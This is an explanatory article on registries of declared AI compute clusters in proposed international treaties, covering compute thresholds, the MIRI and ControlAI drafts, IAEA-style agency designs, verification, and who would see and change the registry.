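# Registries of declared compute clusters in proposed international AI treaties

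## What a registry of compute clusters is and what it would count

A registry of compute clusters is a list of the sites where states hold large numbers of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Several draft treaties would require governments to supply the entries. An international body would keep the list, or states would exchange their entries directly. Inspectors could visit the listed sites to check that nobody there was training a larger model than the treaty permitted. No such treaty is in force as of December 2026.

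In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete agreement in which the United States and China would be the leading members. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

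### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. It performs large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A cluster is a set of AI chips in one place, or networked closely enough to work on one job.

Clusters are used for training and inference. Training sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both, so counting them does not show whether a cluster is being used for training or inference.

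Two similar abbreviations measure different things. FLOP is a count of arithmetic operations and gives the total size of a training run. FLOP/s is operations per second and gives the capacity of a chip or a cluster. They stand to each other as distance stands to speed, and one formula links them:

training time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

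Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit of comparison, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Chips rarely reach their peak, partly because they sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish. Scher and colleagues assume half of peak when they estimate training costs. On that assumption, 1,000 H100s perform about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that 1,000 H100s would reach in about 23 days and 64 H100s in about a year.

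Leading developers work on a much larger scale. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI hardware and models from public evidence, lists the training of xAI's Grok 4 model as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same 1,000 chips would take 32 years to complete it. Many developers do not publish how much compute they use, so larger runs may well exist.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, units of capacity equal to one H100. The conversion depends on the precision of the arithmetic, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, compares chips on 8-bit operations, whereas the H100's figure of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit ones. Epoch's researchers say that the choice seldom changes the ratio between two chips by much. A treaty would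 still have to specify the precision, or two governments could count the same building differently.

### Why the proposals settled on chips

Progress in AI also depends on algorithms, and a treaty could try to control those. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives the reason for starting elsewhere: software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while hardware passes through a few bottlenecks. (The draft restricts some research too, but as a second line of control.)

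According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and on fast memory that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. An H100 chip cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a large cluster needs a power supply and a cooling plant that are hard to hide. By contrast, anyone who has a copy of an algorithm can send it abroad in seconds.

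Huawei's Ascend chips are already an exception to the concentrated supply chain. US export controls cut the Chinese company off from TSMC, and it now has the chips made through a separate supply chain. They accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely the bottlenecks are to loosen in this way, and they treat this as a reason to reach one quickly.

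### How many chips there are, and where

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. The total capacity sold by then was also about 20 million H100-equivalents, though the two figures match only by coincidence. Epoch AI puts the capacity in operation at about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming that chips take a quarter of a year to go from sale to use. A registry's designers would likewise have to choose whether to count chips delivered, installed or switched on.

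These totals are already old. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. If the whole stock grew at that rate through 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. This extrapolation is based on uncertain estimates, since most of Epoch's ranges for individual chips and quarters span about a factor of two.

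Epoch AI calculates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. It also found from customs records and production data that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. A registry that included both countries would therefore cover most of the world's stock, but it would cover little without the United States.

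Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Musk's SpaceXAI, is the largest site by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, with 946 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. Company filings suggest it has about 440,000 physical processors, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s. At half of peak speed, the site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under eleven days and pass the draft's 10²⁴ ceiling in half an hour.

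The record for the largest compute cluster was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled about every seven months since. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The order depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) places a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic first, with 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 second. The boundary of a site is also a convention. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and stand less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them. Anyone counting clusters for a treaty would need to know whether a network joins the buildings, since that determines whether the chips can work on one training run.

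### Declaration, inspection and verification

A declaration is a state's formal statement to the other parties (the states bound by the treaty), or to an international body, of which clusters it has and where they are. The registry is the list of these declarations. States would declare only clusters above a certain size, known as covered clusters. The MIRI draft sets this threshold very low, at 16 H100-equivalents. An inspection is a visit to compare a site with its declaration. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where another party suspects a violation, whether or not the site is on the list.

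Verification is the wider task of judging whether a state is meeting its commitments. It draws on inspections, sales records, whistleblowers and "national technical means" (the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing).

A registry helps even when a state deliberately leaves a site out of its declaration, because it changes what an accuser has to prove. Without a registry, the accuser must show that a particular building hosted a forbidden training run, and the evidence for that is inside the building. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any concentration of chips above the size limit outside a monitored facility is itself a breach, so the accuser has to show only that the chips are there.

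Other arrangements also produce lists of chips or clusters, and discussions of AI policy often run them together with a treaty registry.

- **A national licence or reporting rule** binds companies to their own government. The United States has tried reporting rules of this kind. Foreign governments receive nothing from them. A treaty would nevertheless depend on such a law, known as implementing legislation, because private companies own most of the clusters that states would have to declare.
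- **Voluntary disclosure** leaves the choice with the company. Musk has announced chip counts for his data centres, and Epoch AI uses them as evidence. He could stop at any time, and nobody has a right to check.
- **Tracking of single chips** follows each processor from the factory to its successive owners. A registry lists places and what they contain.

Chip tracking and a registry would work best together. If factories shipped a certain number of chips to a country and its declared clusters contain fewer, the government would have to explain the difference. Smuggling can make this difference large. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing capacity.

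MIRI treats the weaker arrangements as steps towards the treaty. The United States and China would first track hardware in their own countries, then periodically tell each other about their most important systems, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify.

### The argument for a registry

The case for a registry has three premises and a conclusion, which this literature treats as a fourth step.

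1. Large training runs need large clusters. (See "The size at which a cluster must be declared".)
2. Governments and inspectors can find and count large clusters. (See "Inspections and the search for undeclared clusters" and "Military and intelligence clusters".)
3. Inspectors can monitor what a counted cluster is doing. (See "How a registry supports limits and pauses on AI training".)
4. An international body can therefore check whether states keep to a training limit, a ceiling in FLOP on the size of permitted runs. (See "Clusters in states outside the treaty", "Whether the United States and China would declare their largest clusters" and "What the evidence supports".)

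Evidence from the past fifteen years supports the first premise. The computation used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, attributes this growth mainly to larger clusters. But how well the premise holds depends on where the limit is set. To finish within a year, a run like Grok 4's needs tens of thousands of chips, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 64, a modest purchase for a company. Algorithms also improve every year, so the same number of operations yields more capability. This pushes cautious drafters towards low limits, at which the clusters needed are no longer very large.

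Epoch AI's researchers have demonstrated the second premise in practice by finding and measuring big sites without any right of entry. They work from satellite images, building permits and company statements. At Colossus 2 they counted 121 chillers in September 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW of equipment; a stock-market filing by the owner gives about 210 MW for the first group of processors there. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, 100 MW supports nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents, more than 7,000 times the size at which the MIRI draft would require a declaration. A treaty body could use satellites to check the largest clusters in such a registry, but would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspectors for the rest.

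The third premise has less support. Three companies (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software firm Cursor) use Colossus 2, and an outside observer cannot tell which of them is training a model and which is serving customers. Inspectors would need chip-use verification, meaning methods for checking what declared chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They hope to replace some of that access later with tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which still need development.

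Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if too few chips remain outside the registry for a forbidden run. How few depends on the compute limit. A violator with 64 hidden H100s could reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take about 6,400, so the registry could miss many small clusters without much harm.

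## The draft treaties and what they would require states to declare

Campaigners and researchers outside government wrote the drafts that would create a registry of clusters. The drafts have three different aims. A standing halt would forbid training above a fixed size from the treaty's first day until the parties agree that resuming is safe. A conditional halt would let developers continue until an agreed sign of danger appears, and then require them to stop. Supervised development would let the largest projects go ahead under inspection. The aim affects how much a state has to declare, and how soon. A standing halt needs a nearly complete list of clusters within months, while supervised development could begin with the few sites that train the largest models.

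### The global compute cap of 2023

*Taking control* (Miotti, October 2023) proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI company, and at ControlAI, which campaigned on the risk of human extinction from AI. He considered voluntary commitments from companies inadequate. He also proposed an international research consortium, MAGIC, and a duty on companies to show that the extinction risk from a powerful model is acceptably low.

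A month later he and Wasil turned the cap into a treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. They took some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Each state would indefinitely prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, both civilian and military. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, which the drafters expected to be lowered as algorithms improved.

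The prohibition covers possession and use as well as development. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight months earlier, and MIRI lists it as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Read literally, the treaty would have taken GPT-4 out of service. Later drafts leave existing models in use.

States would report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. The text defines advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build a system above 10²¹ FLOP. A single H100 running at half its peak speed would reach that total in about 23 days, so practically every modern AI chip qualifies. Because the text gives no figure for "large", each government would have to decide how many chips make a large concentration, and two governments reporting in good faith could use very different thresholds.

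The draft creates no agency to receive these reports. The parties would negotiate one in good faith, along with a protocol for admitting independent evaluators. In the meantime, they would report suspected development of highly dangerous systems to the United Nations Security Council. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it, and a party could leave on six months' notice.

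Miotti and Wasil's definition of FLOP also has a gap, because it counts 32-bit operations, while developers usually train in 16-bit arithmetic or lower. A government trying to evade the ceiling could argue that most of a modern training run did not count. Scher and colleagues later closed the gap by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format the developer uses, whichever is higher.

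### Proposals from 2024 to mid-2025

*A Narrow Path*, published by ControlAI in 2024, is a policy plan in three phases. Countries would first pass laws and set up national institutions strong enough to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would follow, to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Research into AI that people can control would come last. Miotti and Wasil had started with the treaty instead of national law.

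One of the plan's four safety conditions is that AI systems must not improve other AI systems, which has little to do with the size of a cluster. When ControlAI presented the plan on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader objected that this condition would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it applied only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people as code. The reader answered that nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, is a found system. Another reader pointed out that monitoring large data centres does not easily stop progress in algorithms. Both objections matter for registries, because a list of clusters shows where large-scale training could take place but not whether a program on those chips is improving another program.

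The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has given the fullest account of a conditional halt. Its staff first proposed the idea in Time magazine. When a reader of the accompanying post, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, asked for draft treaty language, they replied that none was public yet and that a paper was in preparation. In that paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023. They compared risk thresholds, regulations, types of agreement and five supporting processes: building scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentives for states to join.

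One proposed treaty would set a compute threshold above which development requires rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance. Developers could train above the threshold under the supervision of a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models. The institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. Because the decision to pause would rest on expert judgement about a model, the treaty depends on access to developers and their models as well as on knowing where the chips are.

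In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argued for global limits on inference as well as training. In an appendix he defines the rate of inference compute as the computation that goes into the next output, divided by the time since the last one. For a single neural network running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster in FLOP/s, so a limit on the rate works much like a limit on the size of the cluster that may serve one system. It would also be simpler to check than a training limit, because a declared capacity in FLOP/s already puts an upper bound on the rate, whereas the size of a training run depends on how long the chips have been working on it.

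Aguirre would enforce the limits largely through the chips. A licensing authority would permit a fixed amount of training or inference, after which the user would need new permission. The authority could switch a model off by withholding that permission. A training procedure could also produce cryptographic proof of which code and data went into a model and how much computation it took. If such chips existed in large numbers, the hardware could provide much of what a state would otherwise have to declare about their use. They would not reveal the millions of older chips already installed.

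Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, set out a version of supervised development. He proposed four institutions: national regulation of the most advanced AI, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites), a treaty modelled on the NPT, and a partnership of governments and companies led by the United States. The national rules would depend on the amount of compute and arrive in four phases:

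1. risk assessments before the largest training runs;
2. better cybersecurity, physical security and vetting of personnel;
3. usage reports and audits of data centres;
4. a regulator's decision before a model's release.

Governments would receive information about clusters mainly in the third phase. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. A supervised system can be built that slowly because nobody has to stop training while it is incomplete, but the projects it is meant to supervise would also be growing.

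### The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

By August 2025 MIRI was ready to present its own treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. He acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones.

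The full text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, came out the next month in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft provides for a halt of unlimited duration under a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), open to all states.

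This draft replaced the 2023 term "large concentrations" with a numerical threshold. States would have to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, twice the level the book had mentioned as clearly safe. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed it. Each state would submit a register of such clusters to the ISIA within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days.

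Besides declaring clusters, states would notify the ISIA of any planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, even between two sites in the same country. They would also report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before the runs begin. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction. Otherwise, a government could write off chips as scrap and install them elsewhere.

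### How the MIRI draft fits together

The agreement by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025 and reuses most of these provisions. Its five main parts are limits on training, declared facilities, monitoring of chip production, restrictions on research, and enforcement. Its Coalition Technical Body (CTB) does the practical work that the earlier draft gives to the agency, under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China.

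The limits divide training into three bands. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without telling the CTB. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, then wait for approval. Larger runs are forbidden unless the CTB grants an exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Models that predate the agreement may stay in use, but further training is capped at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had published the parameters of many of these, so recalling them would have been impossible.

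States would have to move their covered clusters into declared facilities within the same 120 days, and the CTB could tell them to consolidate further if there were still too many sites to monitor. Inspectors would then check how the chips were being used, and the operator would have to shut down any facility where inspectors could not rule out forbidden work. For a country with thousands of small university and company clusters, these requirements would be far more disruptive than declaring the clusters where they stand.

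Monitoring chip production keeps the list up to date. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should still search for old chips, even though production is growing fast, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their share of the world's stock. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

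The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training, because such research reduces the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch. The computation needed to train a model of given ability has fallen about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, six-tenths of one H100 could do the training that takes 16 today, and inspectors would have to look for single machines. A sudden advance could cause a larger drop at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2. The draft would also restrict work on spreading a training run over many separate sites, because a violator could use such methods to combine clusters too small to declare.

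Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the plan, and the drafters say they regret having to include it. They think it is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers here, since a registry of chips gives little evidence of what researchers are working on.

Enforcement begins with a request for clarification, which a state must answer within five days, and can proceed to sanctions. As a last resort, parties could launch cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, including in states that have not joined. A government that submits a register would be disclosing the locations of its most valuable computing sites to a body run by two powers with the means to attack them. The draft limits such operations to actual attempts to develop superintelligence,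 but a cautious defence ministry might still hesitate to disclose the sites.

### What changed between the versions

The main change from the September treaty to the November agreement is who makes the decisions. The September treaty would have given the ISIA a conference of all parties and a council of 15 states voting by majority. In the November agreement, Scher and colleagues let the CTB act only when the United States and China both agree. They argue that no agreement is viable without these two countries and that a small council can act quickly. The drawback is that either country could block an inspection of its own sites, whereas a majority of the council could have overruled it under the September treaty.

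Approval of medium-sized training runs also became stricter. Under the September treaty, a state could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. The November text requires written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. It also limits these runs to a list of approved techniques, so states cannot use them to test new algorithms.

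Confidentiality weakened at the same time. The ISIA would have kept what it learned about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The CTB would pass this information to the United States and China to help each verify the agreement independently, so an American company's declaration would routinely reach the Chinese government. The rules on moving chips also tightened, because the CTB must approve in advance transfers that the ISIA only had a right to observe.

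The drafters have since made minor revisions to the November text, but left the size of a covered cluster, the training limits and the deadlines for the register unchanged. A later version names the training limits, such as the "Strict Threshold" for 10²⁴ FLOP, where earlier ones repeated the figures. It also adds a memory figure of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, to the definition of a covered cluster. In 2026 the paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. Scher and colleagues left the articles of the agreement out of that version and refer readers to the full report.

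Three of the proposals are written as treaty articles, which makes their terms easy to compare:

| Draft | Training limit | Size at which a cluster must be declared | Receiving body | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, November 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP; safeguards above 10²¹ | No size given ("large concentrations") | "Relevant international authorities"; agency to be negotiated | Until the future agency lifts the limit; six months' notice to leave |
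| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, September 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP; reports above 10²² | More than 16 H100-equivalents | ISIA, open to all states | Unlimited; 12 months' notice to leave |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025, later revised | 10²⁴ FLOP; approval above 10²² | More than 16 H100-equivalents | CTB, under the United States and China | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous; 12 months' notice to leave |

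All three texts set the same ceiling on training compute, 10²⁴ FLOP, but it has become much more restrictive in practice. Only a few models had passed it in 2023, and the leading developers now train on hundreds of times as much. A government that signed in 2023 would have given up the next generation of models, while signing today would mean returning to a scale of training that its companies passed years ago.

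### Halting at once, halting later, or supervising

Scher and colleagues favor a standing halt because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will have before it is trained. If a treaty halts training only after a danger sign appears, the halt may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and controls on inference would intrude on far more people than controls on training would. They object to supervised development for a similar reason, because no one yet knows how to make a superhuman system safe, including the regulators who would have to approve it.

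A standing halt also has clear drawbacks, many of which the drafters list. People would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. A government could also abuse the powers to monitor chips and track researchers. A conditional halt requires much less at signing, because developers can continue until the danger sign appears. Its weak point is that safety institutes in rival countries would have to agree that the sign had appeared just when one country's developers had the most to lose by stopping.

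Even if a treaty halted training only after a danger sign, states would have to list their clusters, and inspectors would have to become familiar with them, while training still seemed safe. If governments began compiling their lists only after the sign and took the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows, Colossus 2 could complete about ten training runs the size of Grok 4's in that time.

The drafts combine the aims. Miotti and Wasil would have states rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run that is about to cross the ceiling. Under the MIRI draft, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP go ahead under supervision, and the CTB can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if a model shows worrying abilities. A registry created under one kind of treaty could therefore serve another, provided that the size at which clusters must be declared was low enough for the stricter treaty.

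### The drafters on political will

Scher and colleagues judged that political will was lacking because, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that many of their figures are best guesses that need further study. They believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. That judgement is now a year old, and they warned that further progress in AI could undermine it.

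MIRI returned to the objection in May 2026. Its staff argue that many policies lack political support until shortly before governments adopt them, and that a near miss, a surge of public concern or a better understanding among policymakers could change the position quickly. This is a reason to have a text ready, but it doesn't establish how likely such a change is. MIRI also suggests interim steps beyond tracking hardware and exchanging information. The United States and China could promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, open secure channels between their senior AI officials, and notify each other before major training runs. Advance notice would give each government some practice in declaring its AI projects to the other before either had accepted a limit on them.

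## Proposals for an international agency and who would hold the registry

Most proposals model the body that would receive these declarations on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. People were calling for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, before anyone had worked out what states would have to tell it. The body's design matters to a government deciding whether to sign because it determines who sees the list of that country's clusters and who can tighten the rules later.

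### Calls for an "IAEA for AI"

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three OpenAI founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, made one of the early calls for an international agency. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers deploy their models. Companies would voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme first, and individual countries would follow. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use would help make the idea workable, but they did not propose that states declare either.

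Belfield writes that the Pope, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, and various academics, companies and states made similar calls in 2023 without a substantive plan. Later proposals are more specific. The head of the 2025 French AI summit called for a World AI Organisation with binding standards and audits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, describes Robinson's (2025) plan for a UN-convened agency. Under that plan, the United States and China would start negotiating immediately and have an initial agency by 2028.

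Duties to declare hardware appear mainly in researchers' proposals. Belfield's agency would grow out of the existing AI safety institutes in five phases, with trial audits of data centres only in the last phase. A companion agreement on chips would start by giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and setting up a registry of these chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, also includes chip registries in its plan for a worldwide "pause button" on AI training.

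The IAEA mainly compares what states declare with what its inspectors find. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, inspectors visit declared facilities, cameras and motion detectors monitor them between visits, and accounts track nuclear material from production through storage and use. To find undeclared work, the agency takes environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material, and studies satellite images. Scher and colleagues report that it monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The agency must protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns, and staff who leak them face criminal penalties. It cannot punish a state itself. As *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out, it refers violations to the UN Security Council. Governments, not the agency, control nuclear exports.

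Belfield replies to three of the criticisms made of this comparison. One is that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. He answers that training needs expensive equipment and a great deal of power, and that fewer companies make this equipment than make nuclear equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three suppliers, whereas each of the dual-use nuclear goods under export control has between six and 59. This is a good answer as long as training needs large clusters. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling.

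Another criticism is that governments agreed about the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957, but do not agree about AI. Belfield thinks they already agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and he expects tests by the safety institutes to supply more evidence. But governments could share that concern and still not agree on a limit.

The last criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield cites assessments that it has been remarkably successful, including at detecting violations. North Korea complicates both views. In the 1990s the agency found discrepancies in the country's declarations, which is the kind of detection a registry is meant to make possible, but North Korea later left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

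### Four designs

**An independent agency** would receive the declarations and send its own inspectors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes such an agency, the ISIA. Five of the 15 seats on its council would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten to states elected for two years with a fair geographic spread. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Belfield proposes a milder agency with a mandate, like the IAEA's, both to spread the benefits of AI and to guard against its misuse.

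Under the agreement Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025, an Executive Council made up of the United States and China would govern the registry. The CTB would receive the registers and coordinate the inspections, many of which the parties' own staff would carry out. Either council member could veto the CTB's decisions or block a challenge inspection.

Trager and colleagues propose **certification of jurisdictions**. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would judge whether a state regulates AI to an agreed standard, and leave the state's own regulator to deal with companies and their clusters. They based the idea on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and combating money laundering. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could withhold chips from those states. A state might have to put these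 bans into law to earn its certificate. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the bans, rather than to enforce them, as is usual with international rules.

**Pooled facilities** would bring the largest training runs into one joint project. OpenAI's founders suggested that major governments might set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Belfield's partnership of the United States, its allies and companies would train the most advanced models at a few heavily secured sites. It would start with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The registry of pooled chips would be an ordinary inventory, since the project would own them. Chips elsewhere, which in Belfield's version include all of China's, would still need the usual kind of registry.

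None of the four proposals has been implemented. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and finds that they depend on tools that are not ready, such as on-chip meters that record the amount of computation. An agency could compile a list of clusters without such tools, but it would need people on site to check what the clusters were doing.

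### Who may read the registry

The ISIA, an independent agency, would keep the registers confidential. Its information rules require it to protect state and commercial secrets and do not give any government the right to see another government's register.

By contrast, Article X of the November agreement would require the CTB to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. The CTB could not filter or withhold anything, so neither government would have to trust its staff. China would receive the entry for Colossus 2, for example, and the United States would receive the entry for Huawei's site at Horinger.

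The United States and China would exchange lists of their clusters. Other states, such as Japan or France, would get a worse bargain because they would disclose their clusters to both powers with no right to see either power's list. The Council may, however, share sensitive information with parties it invites to its discussions.

Under certification, a national regulator would know where its country's clusters are and the IAIO would assess the regulator, so no foreign government would need to see a list of clusters. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to reassure states with leading developers, which fear that inspectors would take secrets abroad. They recommend exploring a registry of who owns AI chips, with a unique identifier for each chip, but their scheme can work without one.

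This discretion would make a training limit harder to verify. China would have to accept a certificate as proof that the United States was keeping to the limit, and could not compare a list of American clusters with its own satellite images. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a cluster under direct military control would fall outside it.

### Who can change the thresholds, and how fast

Compute limits need to be revised quickly because training methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a limit that takes six months to revise will be too loose by a factor of about 1.7 by the time it changes.

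Both MIRI texts deal with this by letting the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, immediately change the training limits, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Under the September 2025 treaty, a majority of the council members present can approve it. Ten of the 15 members make a quorum, so six states might be enough. Under the November agreement, the United States and China must both agree.

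The November text gives each Council member a veto over the CTB's decisions but does not specify whether a member could use it during the thirty days. If a member could, an emergency change might last only until one of the two governments objected.

The thirty-day limit also fits badly with the rules on registers. A lower training limit could take effect overnight, but if the Director-General halved the threshold for a covered cluster to eight H100-equivalents, states would have to find the newly covered sites and add them to their registers. Because states need to update these only every 90 days, the change could lapse before any new entry arrived. For the registry, the power is therefore useful mainly for warning the Council that it should act.

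The other designs have no comparable shortcut. Belfield proposes that states agree on risk thresholds at international AI summits, which he expected every six to twelve months. Trager and colleagues propose setting standards where states reach consensus and requiring national regulators to apply them. They suggest allowing six months after a summit just to settle the organisation's structure, though a national regulator could act quickly against a company that broke an existing rule. A pooled project could decide the size of its next training run internally. This would be faster but would remove outside control, because the same people would set the limit and do the training.

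### Who pays, and what other states gain

States with few AI chips have little to declare, but they still have to sign the treaty for a registry to work, because otherwise their territory could be used to host undeclared clusters. The proposals differ in what they offer these states in return for signing.

| Design | Who pays | What a state outside the leading group gains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agency (ISIA) | All parties, on a scale derived from UN contributions | A vote in the conference of parties, a chance of a council seat, and the right to own AI chips under supervision |
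| Council of two powers (CTB) | Members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The same right to own chips, and possibly security guarantees, with no contribution to the regular budget and no vote |
| Certification (IAIO) | Largely national regulators, which do the inspecting | Access to the markets of certified states, and help with monitoring its own companies |
| Pooled facilities | The governments and companies that take part | Access to chips and a share of the benefits if it is a member |

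Access to chips is the main incentive in most of these proposals. Belfield would allow advanced chips to go only to states whose regulation his proposed agency had certified. Because such an agency would not produce chips itself, it could withhold them only with the cooperation of the few countries that make the chips and the machines used to manufacture them.

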